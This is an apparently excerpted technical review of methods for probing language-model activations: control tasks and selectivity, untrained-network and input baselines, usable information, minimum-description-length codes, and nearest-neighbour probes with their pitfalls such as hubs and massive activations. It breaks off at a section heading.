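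On the first layer of ELMo, the linear probe and the MLP with 1,000 hidden units were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech (97.2% and 97.3%). Both also memorised many random tags, but the linear probe scored 71.2% on them and the MLP 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on real and random tags, was therefore 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. Because the MLP was so much better at memorising, its extra 0.1 points of accuracy on real parts of speech are hardly evidence of nonlinear structure.

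Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer partly because the word itself is easier to recognise there, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

A probe can have high selectivity even when the network does not encode the property, because a control task measures only how well the probe can memorise, and a probe can also compute the property from other features. Barez and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. In the earlier example with four clusters, an MLP with two hidden units can always tell whether the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. The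 same MLP would do little better than chance if it had to learn random yes-or-no labels for thousands of words from those two coordinates. Its selectivity would be close to the maximum, even though the network stored only the two signs and the probe combined them.

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks for other reasons. The ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. A nearest-neighbour probe comes close to this. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to penalise memorising, since it is part of knowing a language. Control tasks are also unlike natural language because they give each word a single random tag, whereas "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. These are good reasons not to choose a probe by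 selectivity alone, but the control is still useful for checking whether an MLP could have reached its score by memorising.

A control task works only if it assigns random labels to something that appears in both the training and the test data, such as a word or a position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control therefore gives each position a random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by 0.284 AUC on average for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

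Any probe will fail a control in which nothing carries over from training to test, however much the probe can memorise. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes to detect concepts such as ambition in short passages. As one control, they randomised the training labels and tested the probes on the true labels. Accuracy fell to about 50%, which they take as evidence that the probes had not learned the concepts themselves. But random training labels contain no information about the true ones, so a probe with a million hidden units would also have scored about 50%. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same kind of shuffling, which is a reasonable way to check the chance level but doesn't measure a probe's capacity.

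Another option is to make memorising useless in the real task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) splits its data so that no word pair or triple in the test set occurs in training, though the individual tokens do. Memorising the training pairs therefore doesn't help a probe on the test set. A probe could still compute the answer from the tokens, so this approach doesn't replace a comparison with the input.

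### Probing an untrained network

A researcher can test whether training made a concept easier to read by running the same inputs through a network with the same architecture but random weights, then fitting the same probe with the same tuning. It's best to repeat this with several random initialisations. Random layers still mix information from different words, and Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that they can do so without losing any of it. The probe's performance on this network doesn't depend on anything the randomised layers would have learned in training.

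Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings (its initial vectors for single words) and used an untrained network above them. The results are closer than one might expect:

| Task and probe | Untrained layers | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 96.3% | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Part of speech, MLP | 97.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Grammatical links, bilinear | 79.9% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
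| Grammatical links, MLP | 86.5% | 92.5% | 89.5% |

The second task requires scoring pairs of words, so it uses a bilinear probe instead of a linear one. With an MLP, ELMo's second layer does slightly worse on parts of speech than the untrained layers. Hewitt and Liang argue that this doesn't mean the second layer has learned nothing about parts of speech, because the linear probe's selectivity is 31.4 on that layer and 20.6 on the untrained layers. Probes on the untrained layers can rely more on recognising words, so similar scores may have different causes.

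The gap between the MLP and the bilinear probe should also be measured on an untrained network. On grammatical links, the MLP beats the bilinear probe by 2.8 points on ELMo's first layer and by 6.6 points on the untrained layers. Training raised both scores and narrowed the gap, so much of the MLP's advantage on ELMo may come from its own computation rather than from grammar that ELMo stores nonlinearly.

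An untrained network is a demanding baseline for a probe's accuracy, but beating it doesn't show that the trained network represents a particular concept. Training might make words in general easier for the probe to recognise, and the probe could then use those words to compute many concepts that the network itself never represents.

### Probing the input

A probe on the network's input, most simply on its embeddings, shows how much the network's processing adds, but the result depends heavily on which embeddings are used. Abdelwahab and colleagues' probe for ambition in Llama-3-8B scored 91% on the last token's activation at layer 15. On the last token's embedding, accuracy was close to 50%, as one would expect from a single word out of context. A linear probe on the average of all the embeddings in the passage scored 87%, which reduces the gap from about 41 points to 4. Much of the concept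 was therefore available from the words alone, regardless of their order.

Text features computed without the network make an even stricter baseline. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* fits its classifier to counts of three-to-five-character strings, with extra weight for rare ones. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, requires a control with random labels and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of questions. For a nonlinear result, at least one input baseline should use the same nonlinear probe. Comparing an MLP on activations with a linear probe on embeddings would attribute to the network any accuracy gained by using an MLP.

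Pimentel and colleagues formalise this comparison with what they call a control function $c$, which replaces an activation with something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word. The gain is the information that this replacement loses, estimated from the losses of two probes:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) \approx H_{q_2}(T \mid c(R)) - H_{q_1}(T \mid R)$$

For English parts of speech, the loss was 0.39 bits with fastText vectors and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits out of a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits. For grammatical relations, which depend more on context, the gain in English was 0.55 bits. This was about 12% of the total uncertainty, the largest share in any of the eleven languages.

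Subtracting a baseline can be unfair to a network that represents only what the input leaves open. Suppose the activations identify the part of speech of ambiguous words like "love" and contain nothing about the rest. A probe on these activations would score worse than one on word vectors, because most words are unambiguous. *Conditional probing* avoids this by giving the baseline $B$ to both probes:

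$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Conditional probing compares two probes. One gets the word vector joined to the activation, and the other gets the word vector joined to a row of zeros, so the difference between their scores measures only what the activation adds. On coarse parts of speech, ELMo's two layers scored 0.20 and 0.16 bits above the word vectors with ordinary subtraction, and 0.22 and 0.20 bits with conditional probing. The second layer had therefore lost less of the contextual information than subtraction suggested.

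### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace mutual information with a quantity that depends on who is reading. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but hardly any that a reader without the key can use. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a class of probes, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains for this class is the lowest average loss that any member can achieve:

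$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](T)\right]$$

The $\mathcal{V}$-information is the drop in uncertainty when the probe gets to see the activation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. For smaller classes, the data processing inequality no longer applies, so computation can create usable information, as decryption does. A network can therefore make a concept more usable from one layer to the next, a change that mutual information cannot measure.

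In the four-cluster example, the label has 1 bit of entropy. Logistic regression does no better than guessing, so linear probes can extract 0 bits of information about the label from the activations. Quadratic probes can extract 1 bit, or nearly 1 bit. The difference is the probe gap in bits.

To estimate $\mathcal{V}$-information, a researcher trains a probe from the class, measures its loss on test data, and subtracts this from the loss of a predictor that uses only the label frequencies. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks with more data and grows with the flexibility of the class, so an MLP needs more examples than a linear probe for an equally reliable estimate. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single examples, which is negative when the input makes the prediction worse.

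The conditional form is what *Conditional probing* estimates when it measures performance by loss:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R)$$

If $B$ is the whole input and $\mathcal{V}$ includes every function, this value is always zero, because some function in $\mathcal{V}$ can compute the activations from the input. A positive value therefore means that the network did some computation that this class of probe could not do by itself. This comes closer than selectivity to showing whether the probe computed the concept, but the answer depends on $\mathcal{V}$, which the researcher has to choose.

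### Measuring the effort of learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how easily a probe learns and how well it performs after training. They imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well reduces the bits needed to send them, but Bob needs the probe too, so the total includes the bits needed to describe it.

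In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any probe. Then both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. If there are $K$ possible labels and the blocks end at examples $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_m$, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels } t_i + 1 \text{ to } t_{i+1} \mid \text{their activations})$$

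where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Sending them without a probe costs 1,000 bits. If 100 examples are enough to train a probe that gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 labels cost 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 237 bits. If the probe needs 500 examples to get that good, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate.

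This is easy to run, since it only means training an ordinary probe on growing portions of the data. Voita and Titov used eleven steps, from 0.1% of the data to all of it. Their other method, a variational code, treats the probe's weights as uncertain and charges for how precisely Alice has to specify them:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)$$

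Here $\alpha$ is the distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution Alice learns. The variational code requires a special kind of probe. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that variational codes often give much looser estimates than online ones, but on Voita and Titov's tasks the two led to the same conclusions.

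They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a two-layer MLP. The table gives the real task first and the random tags second:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight cases, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational method also pruned the probe as it trained. On layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones.

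Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment on parts of speech, the probe's accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on the same layer when the weights above the embeddings were random, but the code was about 50% longer with the random weights.

A short code doesn't prove that the network computed the concept. In the four-cluster example, an MLP could learn the pattern from a few dozen points, so the code would be short even though the MLP does the combining. Comparing the result with that from an untrained network or the raw input helps here, and using code length makes the comparison more sensitive. *Conditional probing* points out that a researcher must also still choose a type of probe.

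### When is a probe too complex?

Researchers have not agreed on an answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) still describes the preference for simple probes as disputed. Hewitt and Liang favour probes with high selectivity, and Pimentel and colleagues favour whichever has the lowest loss. (The same trade-off returns when researchers change activations through a flexible map instead of reading them.)

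Zhu and Rudzicz argue that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' gain are nearly the same criterion. If one measures both by loss, each differs from the true information $I(T;R)$, up to a constant, by

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - \mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\|\, q_c)$$

where $c$ marks the control version. Both are accurate when the probe fits the real task and the control about equally well. The derivation assumes perfect randomisation, meaning that the control's labels or inputs contain no information about what they are paired with. That isn't true of Hewitt and Liang's random tags, which depend on the word, or of fastText vectors, which identify it.

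The two criteria agree only weakly. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked over 10,000 probe settings by both, and the rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because it matches the correlation between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. These low correlations more naturally suggest that none of the measures ranks probes reliably, so two researchers using different criteria could easily choose different probes. Both criteria supported some rules of thumb, such as preferring small probes and adding a small penalty on large weights.

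Since there is no agreed limit on probe size, it makes sense to report results for several sizes. Abdelwahab and colleagues did this for linear probes by compressing the activations first. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 74% with 20 parameters, 80% with 80, and 91% with all 4,096. For an MLP, researchers can vary the number of hidden units instead. The result is more convincing if the MLP beats the linear probe with 10 hidden units than if it needs 1,000.

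### What to expect beside a nonlinear result

A claim that a network stores a concept nonlinearly should come with at least the following:

- a well-tuned linear probe on the same activations;
- a control task whose random labels belong to something that recurs in the test data, with the same nonlinear probe;
- both probes on an untrained copy of the network, so that readers can compare the gaps;
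- both probes on the input, including averaged embeddings if the concept belongs to a whole passage;
- scores for several probe sizes, or an online code length.

Recent papers differ in how many of these controls they include. Li and Subramani measure the gap between probes in selectivity, which accounts for memorising. *What are They Thinking?* reports results for embeddings and several probe sizes, but not for an untrained network. This omission matters less than it would for an MLP, because the paper's claims are about linear probes.

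A nonlinear probe needs fewer controls when it does no better than a linear one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained small models on tasks such as tracking nested brackets, and in some of these models a linear probe could barely read the depth of nesting. An MLP probe did no better. At one layer of a transformer, it scored 52.5% and the linear probe scored 56.0%. Since the MLP found nothing extra, there is no improvement that might have come from the probe learning the task by itself, and the main question is whether the researchers trained it well enough.

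## Running a nearest-neighbour probe

A poor score from an MLP probe may only mean that the training went badly. A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) probe has no training of this kind. It stores labelled activations and gives each new activation the most common label among the $k$ stored ones closest to it. For a yes-or-no concept, its score is the share of true examples among those neighbours:

$$\hat{p}(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(h)} \mathbf{1}[y_i = 1]$$

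Here $N_k(h)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest stored activations. If three of the five nearest are labelled true, the score is 0.6 and the probe outputs "true". A researcher runs the probe as follows.

1. Collect activations at one layer and position, and split them by source into training, validation and test sets, as for any other probe.
2. Compute any centring or scaling on the training set alone, and apply it to all three sets.
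3. Store the training activations with their labels.
4. For each validation activation, measure the distance to every stored one and let the nearest $k$ vote. Repeat this with several values of $k$ and several distances, and keep the best combination.
5. Score the test set once with that combination.

ngc-learn's *Source code for ngclearn.utils.analysis.knn_probe* provides a ready-made kNN probe in Python. Fitting it only involves storing two arrays, but the probe can still memorise its training data. Storing 10,000 activations of 768 coordinates each means keeping 7.7 million numbers, compared with 769 for a linear probe. With $k = 1$, the probe gets 100% accuracy on its own training data even if the labels are random, because every point is its own nearest neighbour. A kNN probe therefore needs control tasks as much as an MLP does.

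The probe tests whether activations that lie close together share a label. It makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary between labels, so it can handle the earlier example with four clusters, provided the clusters are tight. In image research, kNN accuracy is an established way to evaluate a network's features. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes it alongside linear probing. The difficulty is deciding how to measure closeness.

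### Choosing a distance

The usual options are Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and whitened (or Mahalanobis) distance:

$$\|h - h'\| \qquad\quad \frac{h^\top h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|} \qquad\quad \sqrt{(h-h')^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-h')}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training activations. Cosine similarity ignores how long the vectors are. It picks the same neighbours as Euclidean distance does after rescaling every activation to length 1, because the squared distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine.

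Subtracting the mean activation (centring) leaves Euclidean and whitened distances unchanged, but it can greatly change cosine similarities. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the mean is (10, 0), centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine similarity becomes −1. Activations often share a large common component, so it is worth trying cosine similarity both with and without centring.

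Dividing each coordinate by its spread stops coordinates with large values from dominating the distance. Whitening also removes correlations, so that every direction counts equally. This helps if the concept lies along a direction with little variance, but it also magnifies any direction that contains only noise. Whitening needs a lot of data, because for 768 coordinates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has about 295,000 distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer examples than coordinates. Adding a small constant to its diagonal makes it invertible, but the constant has to be tuned.

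### Choosing k and the threshold

A small $k$ makes the vote noisy, while a large one brings in activations that are not very close. With two classes, an odd $k$ avoids ties. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) reports accuracy for several values of $k$, on images of 218 different signs. Its network's accuracy rose from 13.7% at $k = 1$ to 17.0% at $k = 20$. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs rose from 6.1% to 8.4%, so the choice of $k$ did not change which network did better. Reporting a range of values takes little extra computation, since the researcher only has to sort the neighbours once.

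Some versions of the probe give closer neighbours more weight, for example in proportion to one over the distance. With hundreds of coordinates, this weighting usually changes little because the neighbours' distances are similar. For example, neighbours at distances of 42 and 43 get weights that differ by about 2%.

Unequal class sizes cause more trouble. If only five stored examples are true and $k$ is 11, "true" can never get a majority, however well the examples cluster. A researcher can store equal numbers from each class, which throws data away, or give votes from the rarer class more weight. They can also keep the score $\hat{p}$ and choose a threshold on validation data.

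In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) took the last approach with a detector for malicious prompts. They stored roughly 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples, averaged the kNN scores over a range of layers, and set the threshold to flag at most one in 1,000 harmless validation examples. For prompts with images, the threshold was 0.06 on Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and 0.95 on Google's Gemma 3. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have given a very different balance of errors on each model. An AUC doesn't require a threshold, so it is a better measure when the question is only whether a concept is present.

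### The Cover-Hart bound

Nearest-neighbour classification has a famous guarantee, which Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, proved for the case of unlimited data. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve from the activations, and $R$ the error rate of the probe with $k = 1$. For two classes,

$$R^* \le R \le 2R^*(1 - R^*)$$

If inputs with activation $h$ are true with probability $\eta$, the best rule picks the more likely label and is wrong with probability $r = \min(\eta, 1-\eta)$. With unlimited data, the nearest stored activation is practically at $h$, so its label is a second draw with the same probability $\eta$. The two draws disagree with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$, which equals $2r(1-r)$. This is never less than $r$, which gives the lower bound on $R$. The average of $r$ over all activations is $R^*$, and because $2r(1-r)$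 curves downwards, its average is at most $2R^*(1-R^*)$, which gives the upper bound.

If the 1-NN error is 18%, then $R^*$ lies between 10% and 18%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. $R^*$ is 10% if every activation has a 10% chance of the less likely label. It is 18% if the label is certain for 64% of activations and both labels are equally likely for the other 36%. Cover and Hart's proof required some smoothness, but Devroye's *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981) showed that the result holds for every distribution of activations and labels.

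The guarantee is of little use for real activations, because the nearest stored activation is rarely near enough. Cesa-Bianchi (2024), in *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor*, derives a bound for $m$ stored points with $d$ coordinates, each between −1 and 1:

$$R_m \le 2R^* + 4c\sqrt{d}\; m^{-1/(d+1)}$$

The constant $c$ limits how quickly $\eta$ can change with distance. For 768 coordinates and a million stored points, the last factor is 0.98 and the whole extra term is about 109$c$. Even if $c$ is only 0.01, the bound exceeds 1, so it rules out no error rate. Halving the extra term would take $2^{769}$ times as much data, because the proof divides the space into small cubes and requires a stored point in most of them. Cutting each coordinate's range in half already gives $2^{768}$ cubes.

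This is a worst case, and real activations probably fill only a small part of the space, but the bound may not hold on a particular dataset. An error of 18% still implies that $R^*$ is at most 18%, because no probe can have a true error rate below $R^*$. But it no longer shows that $R^*$ is at least 10%, so a poor kNN score is weak evidence that other probes would do badly.

Even if the bound held, we would learn little about the network from it. Different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token, so $R^*$ is zero at every layer for any label that the prompt determines. The 1-NN error with unlimited data is therefore also zero.

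### When noise hides the concept

A kNN probe can miss a concept that a linear probe detects perfectly. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for true examples and −1 for false ones, and 1,000 other coordinates are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

For two random examples, each noise coordinate adds 2 to the squared distance on average, with a variance of 8. Together the noise coordinates add about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. A difference in label adds $(1-(-1))^2 = 4$. The noise therefore mostly determines which point is nearest, and that point's label is nearly random.

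With 2,000 stored examples, half of them true, a kNN probe classifies about 55% of new examples correctly at $k = 1$ and about 60% at $k = 11$. Letting half the stored points vote would raise accuracy to about 82%, because so many votes average out some of the noise, but a vote that large hardly tests whether neighbours share a label. A linear probe that puts all its weight on the first coordinate makes no errors. Fitting the labels +1 and −1 by least squares finds exactly this rule, since there are more examples than coordinates.

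So a kNN probe is not strictly stronger than a linear probe. It does better on the four clusters but worse in this example. The same problem arises in language models, because an activation carries information about many things besides the concept under study, and all of that information is noise to a kNN probe.

The usual fixes don't work here. Every coordinate already has a variance of 1 and none are correlated, so scaling and whitening change practically nothing. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions with the most variance, so it is no more likely to keep the relevant direction than any other. A projection that uses the labels to find the relevant directions would help. But that projection is itself a trained probe, so the researcher has to fit it on training data only and include it in every control. A good score after the projection no longer shows that examples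 with the same label were close together in the original activations.

### Neighbours that are close for other reasons

Noise makes a kNN probe miss a concept. Other features of the data can lead the probe to group activations by something other than the concept, and its score may then be too low or too high.

**Massive activations.** Language models often have very large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied lay along a single direction. That direction accounts for the same share of the average squared distance between two activations, because this distance is twice the total variance. If the large values occur at only a few tokens, distances between activations at the other tokens are unaffected, so the relevant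 share is the one at the positions the probe reads.

Leaving out the first token is sometimes enough. In Llama-3.1-8B it cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Switching to cosine similarity may not help either. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), cited by Delisle and Tan, found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate cosine similarity too. A more direct fix is to remove the dominant direction from every activation before measuring distances, as Delisle and Tan do before training sparse autoencoders. This also removes any information the direction carries about the concept, so it is worth checking how well the direction alone predicts the label. If removing the direction leaves most of the neighbour lists unchanged, it had little effect on the probe's results.

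**Hubs.** In high-dimensional data, a few points, called hubs, tend to be among the nearest neighbours of many others. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) explain in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* that this happens when all distances are nearly equal. Among 10,000 distances between random Gaussian points in 300 dimensions, for example, none is below 20 and most are around 25. A point slightly closer than the rest to the centre of the data then becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, without being much like any of them.

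To detect hubs, a researcher counts how many neighbour lists each point appears in. The average count is exactly $k$, since every point has $k$ neighbours. If the counts are very uneven, hubs are present, and the standard measure of this is their skewness:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{N_i - \bar{N}}{\sigma_N}\right)^3$$

where $N_i$ is the count for point $i$, and $\bar{N}$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. Nielsen and colleagues took final-layer activations from five language models on 50,000 text fragments per dataset. The skewness was high, and the hubs were neighbours of fragments with quite different meanings. In a kNN probe, each hub votes on a large number of test items, so one wrong label on a hub can do a lot of damage.

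Nielsen and colleagues recommend correcting for hubs in such comparisons. One correction, mutual proximity, treats two points as close only if each is unusually close to the other compared with the other points. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) combined it with normalising the coordinates, on sentence vectors of 768 coordinates. Where the skewness was above 2.5, the combination lowered kNN classification error in all but three cases.

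*Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), a study of words that describe piano performances, found that the correction made retrieval worse for neighbourhoods smaller than the size it had been set for. Mutual proximity also makes the distance between two activations depend on the rest of the dataset, so adding examples can change which activations count as neighbours.

**Near-duplicate prompts.** The leaks described earlier affect a kNN probe more than most probes, because it works by copying labels from the most similar examples. Typical signs are a few nearest-neighbour distances far below all the others, or a score much higher at $k = 1$ than at $k = 11$. Splitting by source is the main protection. When the same template recurs across sources, the researcher can also skip any neighbour built from the test item's template. This leaves fewer neighbours to choose from and gives a lower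 score than the probe would get on familiar prompts.

Activations are often close because the texts are similar in some obvious way, such as their words, topic or length. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun and looked at that noun's activation. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of its nearest neighbours came from passages ending in the same noun, even though the preceding sentences were different. In the final layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied vocabularies, still far above chance.

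If the label is a fixed property of the word, such as whether it names an animal, a kNN probe can succeed at those early layers just by identifying the word. Putting different words in the training and test sets prevents this. A large $k$ also makes the probe compare different words rather than different uses of the same word. With 100 passages per noun, only 99 others end in the same word as a given passage, so all its neighbours can share that word at $k = 11$, but at least half must end in another word at $k = 200$.

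Topic and length can have the same effect. If the true examples are longer, a probe that groups prompts by length will score well without detecting the concept. If length is unrelated to the label, grouping by length adds noise and pulls the score towards chance. The researcher can check for this by counting how many neighbours share the test item's topic or length and comparing the count with that for random pairs. The researcher can then restrict the vote to neighbours with the same topic and a similar length. If the score stays high, neither topic nor length explains it. However, the restriction tends to lower the score anyway because it leaves fewer stored points.

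### Evidence from language models

There is little recent evidence on kNN probes of language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* includes one in a comparison on 113 datasets, but most other work uses nearest neighbours to build practical tools rather than to test whether a concept is present.

Azov and colleagues built the most detailed recent example, a detector that compares residual-stream activations at the last token by cosine similarity, optionally after compressing them with PCA. For each model, they tested text and images separately, trying all 175 combinations of five values of $k$ from 3 to 11, five PCA settings and seven ranges of layers. The best settings had little in common. On Gemma 3, for example, they were $k = 3$, 64 PCA components and the first half of the layers for text, but $k = 11$, no PCA and the second half of the layers for images.

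The errors are more informative than the overall score. On Gemma 3, the detector caught 99% of the attacks in one set of malicious images and missed all 140 in another. On Phi-3.5, it caught every attack in both sets. The 140 images all show text in the same layout, in one of eight colour schemes. Their activations may well lie in the same region, in which case the detector would tend to catch or miss them together, and they would provide much less evidence than 140 independent tests. Averaging the activations over all tokens, instead of using the last one, caught 76% of the 140 images.

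In plots of the activations, text prompts and image prompts occupied separate regions in all three models. Malicious images formed fairly coherent groups, whereas malicious text overlapped more with harmless text. Since the malicious and harmless training examples come largely from different datasets, some of those groups may reflect the style of a dataset rather than malice. Azov and colleagues had also set a limit on false positives in the validation data, but on Gemma 3 the detector flagged 6% of harmless text prompts in the test set, sixty times that limit.

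Averaging over layers is sensible for a detector, but in a test of presence it hides which layers hold the concept. The study also doesn't compare kNN with a linear probe on the same activations. Azov and colleagues describe a related detector, RCS, that first learns a projection to separate safe from unsafe inputs and then uses nearest neighbours. Its results varied considerably between training runs, so it lacks the consistency that is one of the main attractions of a plain kNN probe.

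*Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (2025) directly compares kNN and linear probes of how a model retrieves information from a question. The kNN probe could distinguish questions with different amounts of irrelevant information, but its scores were low, and the paper favours the linear probe. The inputs were attention weights rather than activations. Attention tends to concentrate on the first few tokens, and this is another form of the noise problem because a kNN probe, unlike a linear probe, cannot learn to give those tokens less weight.

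Searching through stored activations is also slow. One of Azov and colleagues' image probes took about a second per prompt on uncompressed activations. Reducing the activations to 64 PCA components cut this to under 50 milliseconds, with almost the same accuracy. Geiger (2025) tested compression on activations from GPT-2 and the open language model OLMo in *A White-Box Approach to Scalable AI-Explainability*. Near-lossless compression preserved the neighbours almost perfectly. Summarising each activation with PCA and a few statistics saved much more space but changed some of the neighbours. Researchers who compress activations should therefore check on a sample that the neighbours stay the same.

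### Clusters and averages instead of neighbours

Other methods also use distances between activations, but rely less on individual neighbours. The simplest keeps only the average activation of each class. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes a probe of this kind, which scores an activation by

$$\cos(h, \bar{h}^+) - \cos(h, \bar{h}^-)$$

where $\bar{h}^+$ and $\bar{h}^-$ are the averages of the true and false examples. Averaging cancels much of the noise. In the example with 1,000 noise coordinates and 2,000 stored points, assigning each new point to the closer average gives about 92% accuracy. But the boundary between two averages is flat, so this is really a linear probe with a very simple fitting rule. It fails on the four clusters, where both averages are at (0, 0).

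*DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) groups the examples into clusters instead. Each example begins as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the region spanned by the merged cluster (its convex hull) would overlap a cluster with a different label. It stops when no more merges are possible. If it ends with one cluster per label, a flat boundary can separate any two labels.

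On the four clusters from earlier, the algorithm might first join the two true clusters into a strip through (0, 0). It could not then join the two false clusters, because their region would cross the strip. The algorithm would therefore end with three clusters for two labels, which correctly indicates that no linear rule works.

Zhou and Srikumar applied this to 17 parts of speech. Four of five language models gave exactly 17 clusters, and the fifth, RoBERTa-large, gave 1,487. But a linear classifier could still fit 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training examples, so the number of clusters is a poor measure of how nonlinear a representation is. The number can be high because the algorithm never undoes a merge, and a few awkward examples can apparently block many later merges. A low number can also mislead when there are fewer examples than coordinates, because even random labels would then usually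 give a low number.

The distances between clusters are more useful. Zhou and Srikumar divided pairs of labels into three groups by distance and counted how often the best classifier they could find confused the two labels in each pair. When the task was to name the relation between two nouns, the closest group contained 20 of the 45 pairs and accounted for 93% of the errors. For grammatical relations, the closest group accounted for 99.97% of the errors, but this is less impressive because it contained 928 of the 1,081 pairs.

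In all of Zhou and Srikumar's comparisons, assigning each test example to its nearest cluster also beat a 1-NN probe. The method takes more computation, because every proposed merge requires a search for separating planes. Those planes are linear classifiers, so Zhou and Srikumar's description of the method as working "without classifiers" is only partly right.

Nearest neighbours can be informative even without labels. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) finds a word's $k$ nearest neighbours in a model's activations and in a reference, such as the associations the same model produces when prompted, and calculates the share that appear in both lists. This tests whether the same words are similar in both sources, so it suits questions about meaning in general better than questions about one concept. The problems with distance also apply here, since a hub that appears in most of the activation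 lists takes up places that more closely related words would otherwise fill.

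## Where linear, nonlinear and nearest-neighbour probes agree and disagree

On most concepts tested in large language models, a linear probe does about as well as a nonlinear one. Several of the exceptions depend on how the researchers chose the labels, or on what they used in place of a trained linear probe. Only one broad comparison includes a kNN probe.

### Where a linear probe is enough

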